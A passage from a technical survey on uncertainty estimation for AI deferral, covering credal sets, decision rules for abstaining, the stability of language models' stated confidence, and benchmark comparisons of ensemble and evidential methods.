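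The other two measures can give different results when there are three classes. If a system has no information about which class is correct, the Hartley measure is log₂ 3, or 1.58. If it has ruled out one class but has no information about the other two, the measure falls to 1. Maximum mean imprecision is 1 in both situations. However, the Hartley measure takes a lot of computation because the number of groups of classes doubles with every extra class, from 1,024 with 10 classes to about 10³⁰ with 100. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, reduce the computation by finding lower probabilities only for a fixed number of the most relevant groups.

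### Choosing an action from a range

Suppose a system can take an action that pays 1 if it is safe and −9 if it is not. Holding back pays 0. If the probability of safety is *p*, acting has an expected payoff of

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

so acting is better when *p* is above 0.9. Four models give probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.92, which makes the expected payoff 0.2, so a system that averages them acts.

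The credal set runs from 0.80 to 0.97, and the expected payoff of acting from −1.0 to 0.7. Under a unanimity rule, the system takes an action only if it is best under every distribution in the set, and otherwise defers. Here it defers, because acting is best at 0.97 and holding back is best at 0.80. With two actions, the system defers when the threshold of 0.9 lies inside the range. A wider range doesn't necessarily lead to deferral. If the range were 0.3 to 0.8, holding back would be best throughout, so the system would have no reason to defer.

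Under minimax, the worst-case rule described earlier, the system holds back instead, because the worst expected payoff is −1.0 for acting and 0 for holding back. It would not pay even a small fee to a reviewer who knew the true probability but not the outcome, because if that probability were 0.80, the reviewer would also hold back and the fee would be wasted. When a safe default exists, worst-case reasoning can therefore favour the default over deferral. When the choice is between class labels and all errors are equally bad, the worst-case rule is to pick the label with the highest lower probability. Caprio and colleagues include this rule as an option in their classifier.

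The unanimity rule ignores the reviewer's fee altogether. With equal weights on the four models, her advice is worth 0.25, because she would prevent an expected loss of 1.0 if the fourth model were right and change nothing otherwise. A system that uses the weights should defer if she charges 0.1 and act if she charges 0.3. The unanimity rule defers at either price. (If she could find out whether the action was actually safe, she would be worth 0.72 even to the system that averages, and the range would hardly matter.)

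The system can account for the fee without using weights if it minimizes its worst-case regret, measured against this reviewer's choice. The maximum regret is 1.0 for acting and 0.7 for holding back, while the regret for deferring always equals the fee. The system should therefore defer when the fee is below 0.7. This rule also handles narrow ranges more sensibly than the unanimity rule, which always defers when the range is 0.89 to 0.91, even though the reviewer's advice could never be worth more than 0.1.

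### One outlier is enough

Without the fourth model, the range in the example would be 0.95 to 0.97 and the system would act. The unanimity rule therefore has the same weakness as minimax: one outlying model can force a deferral, no matter how many others contradict it.

Adding models can widen the range but never narrow it. Suppose the true probability is 0.96 and each model independently has a 5 percent chance of estimating it below 0.9. The chance of at least one such estimate is 19 percent with four models and 64 percent with 20. An operator who used a larger ensemble to get better estimates would also get many more needless deferrals.

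Wang, Faza and colleagues describe an existing remedy, which discards outlying probabilities before taking the range. But the model at 0.80 may be the only one that detected a hazard. Trimming also indirectly reintroduces the weights, because whether a prediction is kept depends on how many other models agree with it. Relative likelihood, the criterion behind *α*, avoids this by keeping a model if it fits the training data nearly as well as the best one, however unusual its predictions are. That helps only if the training data include examples that a bad model would fit poorly.

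### The same predictions, with and without weights

Comparisons between credal and Bayesian methods usually involve different networks, so a better score may only reflect a better network. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by representing the same collection of predictions for each input both as an equally weighted distribution and as a credal set. They always used the average prediction to choose the class, so within each model family the uncertainty measures could differ only in how they ranked the inputs.

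The predictions came from six families of models: deep ensembles of five networks, three kinds of four-member ensemble that need less computation, and two Bayesian methods that made ten predictions per input. The study trained each family ten times in each setting and applied three measures to each representation. Label-wise variance is the ensemble variance summed over the classes. The Wasserstein measure is the smallest possible total distance from a single distribution to the members' predictions. With two classes, this is the sum of the members' absolute distances from their median.

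In one selective-prediction test, models had to recognize cancerous tissue in lymph-node images from the Camelyon17 dataset. They were trained on images from three Dutch medical centres and tested on about 256,000 image tiles from two others, which used different scanners. The table gives the accuracy-rejection area for this test and the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's photographs of house numbers. Both figures are averaged over the six families.

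| Measure | Representation | Shifted pathology images | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.9637 | 0.7657 |
| Label-wise variance | Distribution | 0.9669 | 0.7694 |
| Wasserstein | Distribution | 0.9683 | 0.8174 |
| Entropy difference | Credal set | 0.9613 | 0.7797 |
| Generalised Hartley | Credal set | 0.9680 | 0.8303 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Credal set | 0.9680 | 0.8038 |

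On the pathology images, the Hartley measure beat variance by 0.0011, or about one extra correct answer for every 900 cases the system kept, averaged over all rejection rates. The Wasserstein measure did slightly better, and its lead over each of the other five measures was statistically significant in all six families. These differences were consistent but too small for most operators to notice. They were just as small on the other five selective-prediction tests, where the Hartley measure never led variance by more than 0.001.

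The measures differed more at detecting unfamiliar images. The Hartley measure had the highest average AUROC on seven of eight dataset pairs, and on SVHN it beat variance by 0.061. But the Wasserstein measure, which needs no credal set, achieved almost four-fifths of that gain and scored well above the credal entropy difference. The choice of measure therefore mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. Treatment of outliers doesn't explain the ranking either, because the Wasserstein measure gives outliers less weight than variance does and a range depends only on the extremes, yet both did better than variance.

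Predictive entropy was not among the six measures, so the study can't show whether any of them beats a first-order score.

A credal set can also rank inputs poorly by uncertainty. Wang, Faza and colleagues tested an earlier method, in which each network outputs lower and upper probabilities directly, on shifted Camelyon17 images. Its accuracy on the inputs it kept fell as it rejected more of those it marked as uncertain, so rejecting inputs at random would have worked better.

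### How often the true probabilities fall inside the set

The unanimity rule is justified if the set contains the true distribution, because an action that is best under every distribution in the set is then best under the true one. This condition is hard to check on ordinary datasets because each input has only one label.

Hofman and colleagues checked it on three datasets that provide a distribution of labels for every input. Such distributions usually come from the votes of several annotators. The researchers counted an input as covered if its label distribution was within the predicted range for every class, with a tolerance of 0.005. The table shows the share of inputs covered, with the average length of the ranges in brackets.

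| Method | Mouse-bone data | MRI data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal ensembling | 3.6% (0.12) | 26.7% (0.13) | 30.5% (0.12) |
| Relative likelihood | 4.5% (0.16) | 83.3% (0.67) | 8.4% (0.09) |
| Credal wrapper | 2.9% (0.14) | 23.3% (0.13) | 29.6% (0.12) |

The sets nearly always missed the label distribution on the mouse-bone data. The only high coverage, 83.3 percent, came from ranges too wide to settle most decisions. Coverage was so low because the average predictions were far from the annotators' labels. On the two real datasets, between 17 and 24 percent of the predicted probability would have had to move to other classes to match the annotators, and ranges about 0.13 wide will usually miss when predictions are that far off.

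The test can count a set as a miss even when it contains the true probability, because the annotators' votes are only a sample. If ten annotators each have a 0.7 chance of choosing a label, the share who choose it will typically be about 0.14 away from 0.7. A miss also changes the decision only when the true probability is on the other side of the threshold. In the earlier example, a range of 0.95 to 0.97 leads to the right action even if the true probability is 0.99. With coverage this low, though, an action can still be wrong when every probability in the set supports it.

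The obvious remedy is to widen the sets, and the engineer can choose by how much. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues tested coverage on CIFAR-10 and on a language dataset with many annotators per item. Several of the ensemble methods could reach only low coverage, but their own method could reach almost any level when they lowered *α*. Wider sets leave more decisions open, so the AI defers more often.

### A credal classifier built from evidential networks

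Caprio and colleagues combine credal sets with the posterior networks described in the previous section. They train several of these networks from different random seeds, take only the average class probabilities from each one's Dirichlet distribution, and form the convex hull of these averages. The method therefore captures disagreement between networks but ignores the spread inside each Dirichlet, which was the main target of the theoretical criticism.

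Their classifier treats the highest entropy in the set as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. To save computation, it replaces the highest entropy with an upper bound:

*u* = (entropy of the most uncertain network) + log₂ *S*,

where *S* is the number of networks. The largest possible entropy with *K* classes is log₂ *K*. If *u* comes within a chosen margin *ε* of that maximum, the classifier abstains. It then reports an excess of aleatoric uncertainty if the lowest entropy is at least half of *u*, and an excess of epistemic uncertainty otherwise. An operator could use this report to send epistemic cases to an expert and keep the aleatoric ones, where an expert with the same information could do little better.

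If the classifier doesn't abstain, it returns the smallest group of labels whose total probability is at least, say, 95 percent under every distribution in the set. A reviewer could then start from two or three candidates instead of the full list.

The upper bound causes a serious problem when there are as many networks as classes, because *u* is then always at least log₂ *K* and the classifier abstains on everything. With two classes, two networks are enough to cause this. If four networks were all 99 percent sure of the same one of four classes, and differed only in the third decimal place, the classifier would still abstain and give epistemic uncertainty as the reason. With 10 classes, three networks and an *ε* of 0.2, the classifier does answer, as long as no network's entropy exceeds 1.54 bits.

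Caprio and colleagues suggest that this reflects the caution of a user who chooses many networks. It looks more like a side effect of the bound, since adding networks that agree gives no reason for caution. Calculating the highest entropy directly, which is a standard convex optimization problem, would avoid this.

On CIFAR-10 with a large image network, the credal classifier built from three networks classified 86.4 percent of the images correctly, compared with 84.1 percent for an ordinary ensemble of three posterior networks. Its AUROC for detecting house-number photographs was 0.780, compared with 0.752 for the ensemble. Its expected calibration error was much worse, at 0.187 compared with 0.037, probably because it reports the lower end of each probability range, which understates confidence by design. These figures don't measure whether the abstention step hands over the right cases.

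Another version needs less computation because it uses a single network and widens that network's prediction into a range. It finds the smallest group of labels with a total probability of at least 95 percent. It then divides the odds by a factor to get lower probabilities and multiplies them by the same factor to get upper ones, choosing the factor that makes the group's lower probability exactly 95 percent. For a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.08, 0.02), the factor is 2.58 and the first class gets a range of 0.47 to 0.86. As with decalibration, the range depends only on the original prediction.

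The uncertainty score for this version is harder to defend. It multiplies the variance of the class *numbers* by a quantity that grows with the factor, so renumbering the classes would change the score. It also gives enormous scores to almost certain predictions, because the more certain the network is, the larger the factor needed to bring the group down to 95 percent. On CIFAR-10, the average epistemic uncertainty was about 4 × 10¹⁶.

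## Confidence that changes when the question is asked again

An engineer with only one language model and no access to its internal probabilities can still ask the model to rate its confidence more than once. Its confidence is unstable if the rating changes while the answer stays the same. The rating may change across repeated samples of one prompt, different wordings, rating scales, or moments in a task.

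Changes in confidence during a task are often harmless, because a model's confidence should change when it learns something. For example, an agent's confidence in a software repair might rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after it runs the tests. But resampling, rewording and changing the scale add no information about the question, so any change in confidence they produce needs another explanation.

Answers that change are a different signal. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures them by the share of a question's rewordings that produce the most common answer. The model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so random sampling doesn't cause the changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave different answers to paraphrases of the same question for 15 to 30 percent of questions on average.

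Mixing the two signals can mislead. Suppose a model answers "Lima" four times with 0.99 confidence and "Quito" once with 0.04 confidence. These numbers are consistent, even though they are far apart, because a model that is almost certain of "Lima" should give "Quito" almost no chance. They would conflict only if all five were for the same answer.

### Two sets of five reports

Suppose the answer stays the same and the model reports its confidence in it five times. On one question it reports 0.80 every time. On another it reports 0.99 four times and 0.04 once.

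| | Five times 0.80 | Four times 0.99, once 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.38 |
| Share of reports below 0.5 | 0 | 20% |

A rule based on mean confidence treats the two questions alike. A system that is asked for its confidence only once, and defers if the answer is below 0.5, would defer on the second question about one time in five by chance.

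The 0.04 could reflect ignorance, if the model knows so little that a small change shifts its estimate. It could also come from the wording, if one phrasing lowers the number for any question. Or it could be noise, a stray number that sampling occasionally produces. Only ignorance gives the engineer a good reason to defer.

She can separate wording from noise by repeating each wording several times:

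total variance = average variance within a wording + variance of the wordings' averages.

If the wording that produced 0.04 does so every time, and the others always produce 0.99, all the variance in confidence comes from the wording. If every wording produces 0.04 about one time in five, nearly all the variance is noise. To detect ignorance, she needs the correct answers to check whether the model is wrong more often when its confidence is unstable.

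*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tests a related idea, that ignorance makes a model suggestible. The researchers generated ten claims for each trivia question and added up the model's confidence in them. The total had a higher mean and median on questions the model got wrong, because the model was confident in several rival claims on some of those questions. On other questions it got wrong, the total was close to 0, as it should be when a model recognises that it doesn't know the answer. This gives the ignorance explanation some support, although the study measured confidence in different answers rather than repeated reports of confidence in the same answer.

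### Why a test needs the average

Measuring spread takes several confidence reports, and their average is more informative than a single report. Suppose half the variance of a single report reflects the chance of being right and the other half is independent noise. One report then has a correlation of 0.71 with the part that reflects the chance of being right, while the average of five has a correlation of 0.91. A method that uses five reports can therefore beat a single report even if its measure of spread adds no information. The right control is the average confidence over the same samples.

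The mean of the confidence reports also limits how widely they can spread. Because no report can exceed 1, a mean of 0.98 caps the standard deviation at 0.14, while a mean of 0.5 allows it to reach 0.5. Spread may therefore predict errors only because it tends to be larger when the mean is lower.

The cleanest comparison applies Hoarau's test of epistemic calibration to one model's repeated confidence reports instead of an ensemble's predictions. Among questions with the same mean confidence, the spread of the reports is useful only if questions with steady reports have a different error rate from those with unsteady reports.

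Few studies test the spread of confidence as a trigger for abstention, and controls for the mean are rarer still. The closest is the method of Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*. They ask each question under five prompts, which range from telling the model to be very cautious to telling it to be very confident. The score is

*c* = *μ* × *a* × 1/(1 + *σ*/*μ*),

where *μ* is the mean of the five confidence reports, *σ* is their standard deviation and *a* is the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. If the answer never changes, the steady set above scores 0.80 and the unsteady set 0.54, so a system with a limit of 0.6 would abstain only on the second.

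Zhou and colleagues compared SteerConf with a baseline that samples one prompt five times. Across five datasets, SteerConf's average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.754 with GPT-3.5 and 0.745 with LLaMA 3, compared with 0.730 and 0.652 for the baseline. Both methods use five samples, so the number of samples doesn't explain the gain. But SteerConf also changes the prompts, averages the reports and counts the answers, and the main results include no score based only on the mean of the same five reports, so they don't show how much the spread adds. The prompts may matter a great deal, since on one counting task the "very cautious" prompt alone raised GPT-3.5's AUROC by 29 percent, with no spread to measure. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which reuses SteerConf as a baseline, also combines mean, agreement and spread.

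One problem with the formula is that its measure of spread also depends on the mean. It divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the score by 10 percent when the mean is 0.9 and by 25 percent when it is 0.3. The formula also pools confidence in different answers. The "Lima" and "Quito" reports above score 0.43, but if the model had reported 0.99 confidence in "Quito", the score would have risen to 0.79 even though the model was flatly contradicting itself. And because the prompts tell the model to raise or lower its confidence, a model that follows instructions well will show a large spread even on questions it can answer correctly.

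### How much stated confidence moves

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how stable stated confidence is before using it in a method for abstention. They asked GPT-4o mini 14,267 factual questions under four paraphrases of the same instructions. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, was about 0.34 under all four. When they varied the confidence scale (0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100 or a percentage), the Brier score ranged from 0.34 to 0.36 and the expected calibration error from 0.38 to 0.41. They conclude that stated confidence is robust to both kinds of change.

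These figures are averages for each prompt, so they don't show whether confidence in a particular answer is stable. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 under one wording and 0.3 and 0.9 under another. The Brier score is 0.45 under both wordings and the calibration error is also the same, but the confidence in each answer changes by 0.6.

A second experiment used 7,870 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases. Zong and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept the median confidence, which would reduce the unsteady set above to 0.99. The calibration error on history questions still varied by paraphrase. It was 0.28 with one and about 0.35 with each of the other four.

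*Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on each of 100 queries, using two different wordings of the request. The two sets of reports correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. At a correlation of 0.86, about a quarter of the variance in one set is unrelated to the other. Some of that variance may be sampling noise, which only a repeat of the same wording could measure.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, used ten wordings and removed sampling noise by always taking the model's most probable output. For each question, they computed the standard deviation of the model's confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. Averaged over 11 models, the standard deviation of stated confidence was only 0.01 on science questions and 0.02 on a set of obscure facts. The unsteady pattern, which had a standard deviation of 0.38, must therefore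 be rare under rewording. It could still occur, though. If one question in 20 had that spread and the rest had none, the average would be 0.019, and a deferral rule would need to find that one question.

The rating scale can matter more than the wording. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its answers to hard multiple-choice questions from 0 to 100, and more than 98 percent of the ratings were 100. Ratings on a scale of ten labelled categories varied enough to analyse.

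### Steady confidence can be uninformative

A stable confidence score may still be useless. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score fixed at 0.5 was perfectly stable, but its AUROC was no better than chance. In their tests on real models, stated confidence was among the steadiest of ten methods, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on the science questions and 0.66 on the obscure facts. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activations was less steady, with average standard deviations of 0.11 on the science questions and 0.08 on the obscure facts, but its AUROCs were higher, at 0.75 and 0.88.

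Some models seem to report about the same confidence whatever the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess the age of an answer's author. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across items. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged 67.7 and had a correlation of 0.12 with being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. If such a model reports the same confidence all five times it is asked a question, the agreement may reflect its habit and give little information about the question.

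Even a large change in confidence can be uninformative. Token confidence is the probability a model assigns to the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four datasets, average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The model, question and answer were the same, so the jump is not a sign of ignorance.

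The change also altered how the answers ranked by confidence. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, mostly because of the instruction in the prompt. Averaging over good and bad prompts could therefore do worse than using the best prompt alone. A thorough test of spread should include the best single prompt as a second control.

### More than one internal signal

If a model has several internal signals of confidence, asking for its confidence in two ways may measure different signals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such signals in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded its token confidence. In a separate query, they showed the model its answer and asked for its stated confidence. They then repeated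 the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1 percent, up from 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question.

Token confidence and stated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped predict abstention even when the analysis already included the other. This was true of stated confidence even though it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, the internal activations just before the answer predicted 39 percent of the variance in stated confidence and 58 percent of the variance in token confidence, and the two predictions overlapped only partly. Kumaran and colleagues infer that abstention draws on a richer internal state than either measure captures.

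They also tested Gemma by changing its activations. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence cut abstention to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5 percent. They had derived the pattern from token confidence, so the result is causal evidence only for token confidence. Kumaran later changed how often Gemma 4 abstained by using a pattern specific to stated confidence.

A gap between the two signals is not necessarily a warning of error, because a signal that predicts when a model abstains need not predict when it is wrong. In Kumaran's tests of four models on two sets of questions, stated confidence had a higher AUROC for predicting abstention than for predicting correctness, by a median of 0.13 on the labelled scale and 0.20 on the numerical one. For token confidence, the median difference was 0.02. When stated confidence changes between askings, the model may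 have become more or less likely to abstain without any change in the evidence for its answer.

Wording also affects whether a model acts on its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The instruction written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions at a threshold of 100 percent. An operator who lets a model decide when to defer therefore has to test the wording of the instruction to defer too.

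### Confidence from past results

Besides asking again, another way to check a confidence report is to look at how similar past reports turned out. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents XConf, a method that keeps a record of a model's past tasks, including its stated confidence, its reflection on its own work, whether it succeeded and the lesson it drew afterwards. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 past cases closest in both task and stated confidence, and computes the share that succeeded. It then shows the model these cases, asks for a revised confidence and averages that with the success rate. If the model succeeded in 60 percent of the cases and revises its confidence to 0.7, the final score is 0.65.

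Zhang and colleagues compared XConf with stated confidence and with ten-sample consistency, which asks the question ten times and measures how often the answers agree. Averaged over four sets of reasoning questions, the most confident tenth of answers was right 98 percent of the time under XConf, 90 percent under stated confidence and 87 percent under ten-sample consistency. The gain was smaller among the least confident answers, where most deferrals would happen. The least confident fifth contained 50 percent of all errors under XConf and 45 percent under stated confidence.

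XConf matched or beat ten-sample consistency on AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons on reasoning, code and image questions, and it needed one full answer instead of ten. Consistency remained better on short factual questions that take little reasoning.

XConf could learn from the results of past tasks, which the other two methods lacked. That advantage doesn't fully explain its lead, because methods that used the same results to recalibrate stated confidence did no better. But the results have to come from an independent source. When the model graded its own past work, it missed the confident mistakes that the record is supposed to reveal, so XConf did worse than with no results at all.

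None of the three methods measures how much a model's reported confidence varies when the question is repeated. Ten-sample consistency counts changing answers, and XConf corrects a single confidence report, much as a defender of Chow's rule would recommend. An engineer could use the same kind of record to test whether the variation helps predict errors, by storing the mean and spread of five confidence reports for each past question and comparing the error rates of steady and unsteady cases with the same mean.

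## Benchmark comparisons with entropy and top-class probability

Predictive entropy and top-class probability can be computed directly from the output of almost any classifier, so a second-order score is worth adding only if it is a better trigger for deferral. Benchmarks can help test this because they rank many methods on the same images. But most of these methods change the model's predictions as well as its uncertainty score, and a larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve can come from either change.

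### What a fair test holds fixed

Suppose a model has accuracy *a* and its uncertainty score ranks every wrong answer above every right one. As the model rejects more inputs, its accuracy on the rest climbs until it reaches 1, and the accuracy-rejection area is

*a* − *a* ln *a*.

For an accuracy of 80 percent, the area is 0.979. With random scores, it would be 0.8.

Now suppose a single network has an accuracy of 80 percent and an area of 0.927, so its score achieves 71 percent of the possible improvement over random scores. An ensemble with an accuracy of 81.8 percent that also achieves 71 percent of its possible improvement has an area of 0.935. The ensemble looks better at knowing when it is wrong, but all it has done is make fewer mistakes. (The accuracies are invented, but Hofman and colleagues measured these two areas for a single network and a deep ensemble.)

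A fair test should therefore start every method from the same base model and give each the same amount of computation. Five networks take five times as much computation as one, and a single larger network might make better use of it. The test should also include the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. This control matters most for deferral, because an engineer with an ensemble can compute both predictive entropy and mutual information from the same outputs. If entropy works just as well, she has no reason to look at the ensemble's disagreement, though she still has a reason to run the ensemble.

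A score can fall short of the ideal area because of randomness that no score could predict. Suppose every input is the toss of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, and the model always answers "heads". Nothing about an input reveals whether the model will be wrong, so no score can raise the area above 0.8. The gap of 0.179 from the ideal is entirely due to randomness. Paplhám and colleagues use a more attainable ideal, which ranks inputs by their true expected loss rather than by whether the answer was wrong. Recalibrating a score cannot close the remaining gap if the inputs stay in the same order.

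### Rejecting uncertain images

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods with an ordinary network on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a ResNet-50 for all of them and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the accuracy-rejection area and the AUROC for detecting two groups of unfamiliar images. "Similar" images belong to classes that resemble ImageNet's but are not in it. "Very different" images show textures and a wide range of plant and animal species.

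| | Accuracy-rejection area | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Sensoy's evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

For the rejection results in the first column, the researchers ranked images by each method's total uncertainty, which for the deep ensemble is predictive entropy. For the detection results in the other two columns, they ranked images by epistemic uncertainty, which for the ensemble is mutual information. The ensemble's area of 0.935 is therefore evidence for averaging several networks, not for using their disagreement as a trigger.

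The ensemble's lead over the single network is 0.008, or about one extra correct answer for every 125 images it kept, averaged over all rejection rates. The ensemble also takes several times as much compute to run. Substitutes that use less compute did worse than the single network. Monte Carlo dropout had an area of 0.921, and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, had 0.912. Both evidential methods did worse still, although their lower accuracy may explain part of the gap.

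The same study compares predictive entropy with top-class probability on the same trained models. Across eight methods on ImageNet, entropy gave the larger area for five and top-class probability for three. Hofman and colleagues call the measures nearly interchangeable for selective prediction. This holds on CIFAR-10, where switching changed the area by at most about 0.001, but less so on ImageNet. For SubEnsemble, another low-cost ensemble, switching from entropy to top-class probability raised the area from 0.902 to 0.925 without retraining, a gain nearly three times the deep ensemble's lead over the single network.

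Temperature scaling also shows how much the first-order score can matter. It divides all of a network's raw class scores by one constant, chosen on held-out images to improve calibration. This never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. It also preserves the ranking of inputs when there are only two classes, but it can reorder them when there are 1,000. In the table, the area fell from 0.927 to 0.914. If the researchers scaled the same networks that they used as the baseline, the whole drop comes from worse ordering, and it is larger than the gain from the ensemble. A second-order score can therefore look impressive merely because it was compared with a poorly chosen first-order score.

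### Detecting unfamiliar images

The second-order scores did better at detection. On very different images, the deep ensemble scored 0.041 higher than the single network, and the credal wrapper, which turns an ensemble's predictions into a credal set, scored 0.049 higher than the single network. But the comparison doesn't include the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, which might have detected these images just as well.

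Temperature scaling is another reason for caution. It raised the single network's AUROC by 0.024, more than half of the ensemble's lead, although a single network's prediction can supply only a first-order score. With CIFAR-10, however, temperature scaling added only 0.002 to the single network's 0.872 on similar images, while the ensemble added 0.029 and the credal wrapper 0.046, so the case for using disagreement is stronger on that dataset.

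Hofman and colleagues also compared measures of disagreement on the same ensemble, which helps show whether measures more complex than plain variance are worthwhile. The table gives averages for the deep ensemble on ImageNet.

| Measure of disagreement | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble variance, summed over classes | 0.746 | 0.791 |
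| Expected regret under 0/1 loss | 0.722 | 0.758 |

Mutual information was clearly better than variance. Variance was even worse at detecting similar images than one ordinary network, which scored 0.777. Mutual information's advantage may come from the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, most probabilities are close to zero, where mutual information gives disagreement more weight than variance does. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, mutual information scored only about 0.01 higher.

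Expected regret under 0/1 loss did worst because it is exactly zero whenever every member picks the same class, which happens for most images, familiar or not. This need not be a defect for deferral, since disagreement that could not change the answer is no reason to consult an expert. Determining whether the members are right to agree requires a separate test against the true probabilities.

### Choosing which examples to label

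The ImageNet experiments don't compare total and epistemic uncertainty on the same task. The study does compare them in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next and then retrains on them. Active learning resembles deferral in that people help where the model is uncertain, but their help improves later predictions instead of settling the present case. Epistemic uncertainty should have an advantage here, since more labels can reduce ignorance but not randomness.

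Choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty usually had no advantage over choosing them by total uncertainty. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, the deep ensemble's accuracy, averaged over the rounds of labelling, was 78.3 percent with epistemic uncertainty and 85.7 percent with total uncertainty. For Monte Carlo dropout, the figures were 65.5 and 82.2 percent. An ordinary network that chose examples at random did better than all of these, at 87.5 percent. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of handwritten letters, the ensemble did about equally well with either score.

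Hofman and colleagues suggest that randomness is greatest near the boundary between classes, where an extra label helps locate it. Their explanation would not apply to deferral, because an expert who sees the same features cannot predict a random outcome much better than the model. The experiment is more useful as a warning that an argument from the definition of epistemic uncertainty can fail in practice.

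### Good scores on less accurate models

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had already measured the quality of a score separately from the accuracy of the model. They tested 18 methods on ImageNet with five training runs each. One test measured how well each score distinguished a model's wrong answers from its right ones, regardless of how many wrong answers there were. On this test, most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's.

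The test gave second-order methods an advantage, because Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 ways of turning a distribution over predictions into a score and kept the best one for each method. The ordinary network still performed nearly as well as most of these methods.

The exceptions were the two evidential methods, which predicted errors considerably better than the rest. They lost this advantage in selective prediction because their underlying predictions were less accurate. Suppose network A gets 90 of 100 images right, network B gets 80 right, and each rejects 20. If B rejects 16 of its 20 errors (80 percent), it is right on 76 of the remaining 80 images, or 95 percent. If A rejects only 7 of its 10 errors (70 percent), it is right on 77 of the remaining 80, or about 96 percent. An operator who has to choose one system should prefer A, even though it detects a smaller share of its errors.

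The two-sided result has since appeared on another dataset, CIFAR-10. Among the 14 methods that Paplhám and colleagues tested, Sensoy's evidential network ordered its own predictions best by regret under logarithmic loss. But its accuracy was 90.3 percent, compared with 95.9 percent for the deep ensemble, and its average regret on the images it kept, across all rejection rates, was six times the ensemble's. Its good ordering is also not evidence for second-order scores, because the network's aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images almost identically (rank correlation 0.999) and worked equally well.

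Mucsányi and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images support the use of disagreement less strongly than the later ImageNet results do. They tested ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, and the score that worked best for a second-order method was often not a measure of disagreement. The best of these methods was a shallow ensemble, which attaches several output layers to one shared network. It performed only as well as the ordinary network when it used mutual information, a measure of disagreement, instead of its best score. It isn't surprising that the two tests favour different scores, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a familiar class and a photograph from an unknown class does not.

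### When both estimates rise together

Mucsányi and colleagues' main finding was that the two components of predictive entropy, average member entropy and mutual information, capture nearly the same thing in practice. If they measured randomness and ignorance separately, one would sometimes be high while the other was low. But their rank correlation on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

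Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too. An image that confuses people may also be one on which the network makes its worst errors. They checked this using CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated the share of people who chose each class as its true probability, and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret. The deep ensemble's estimates of the two quantities were less correlated, at 0.77 on the same images.

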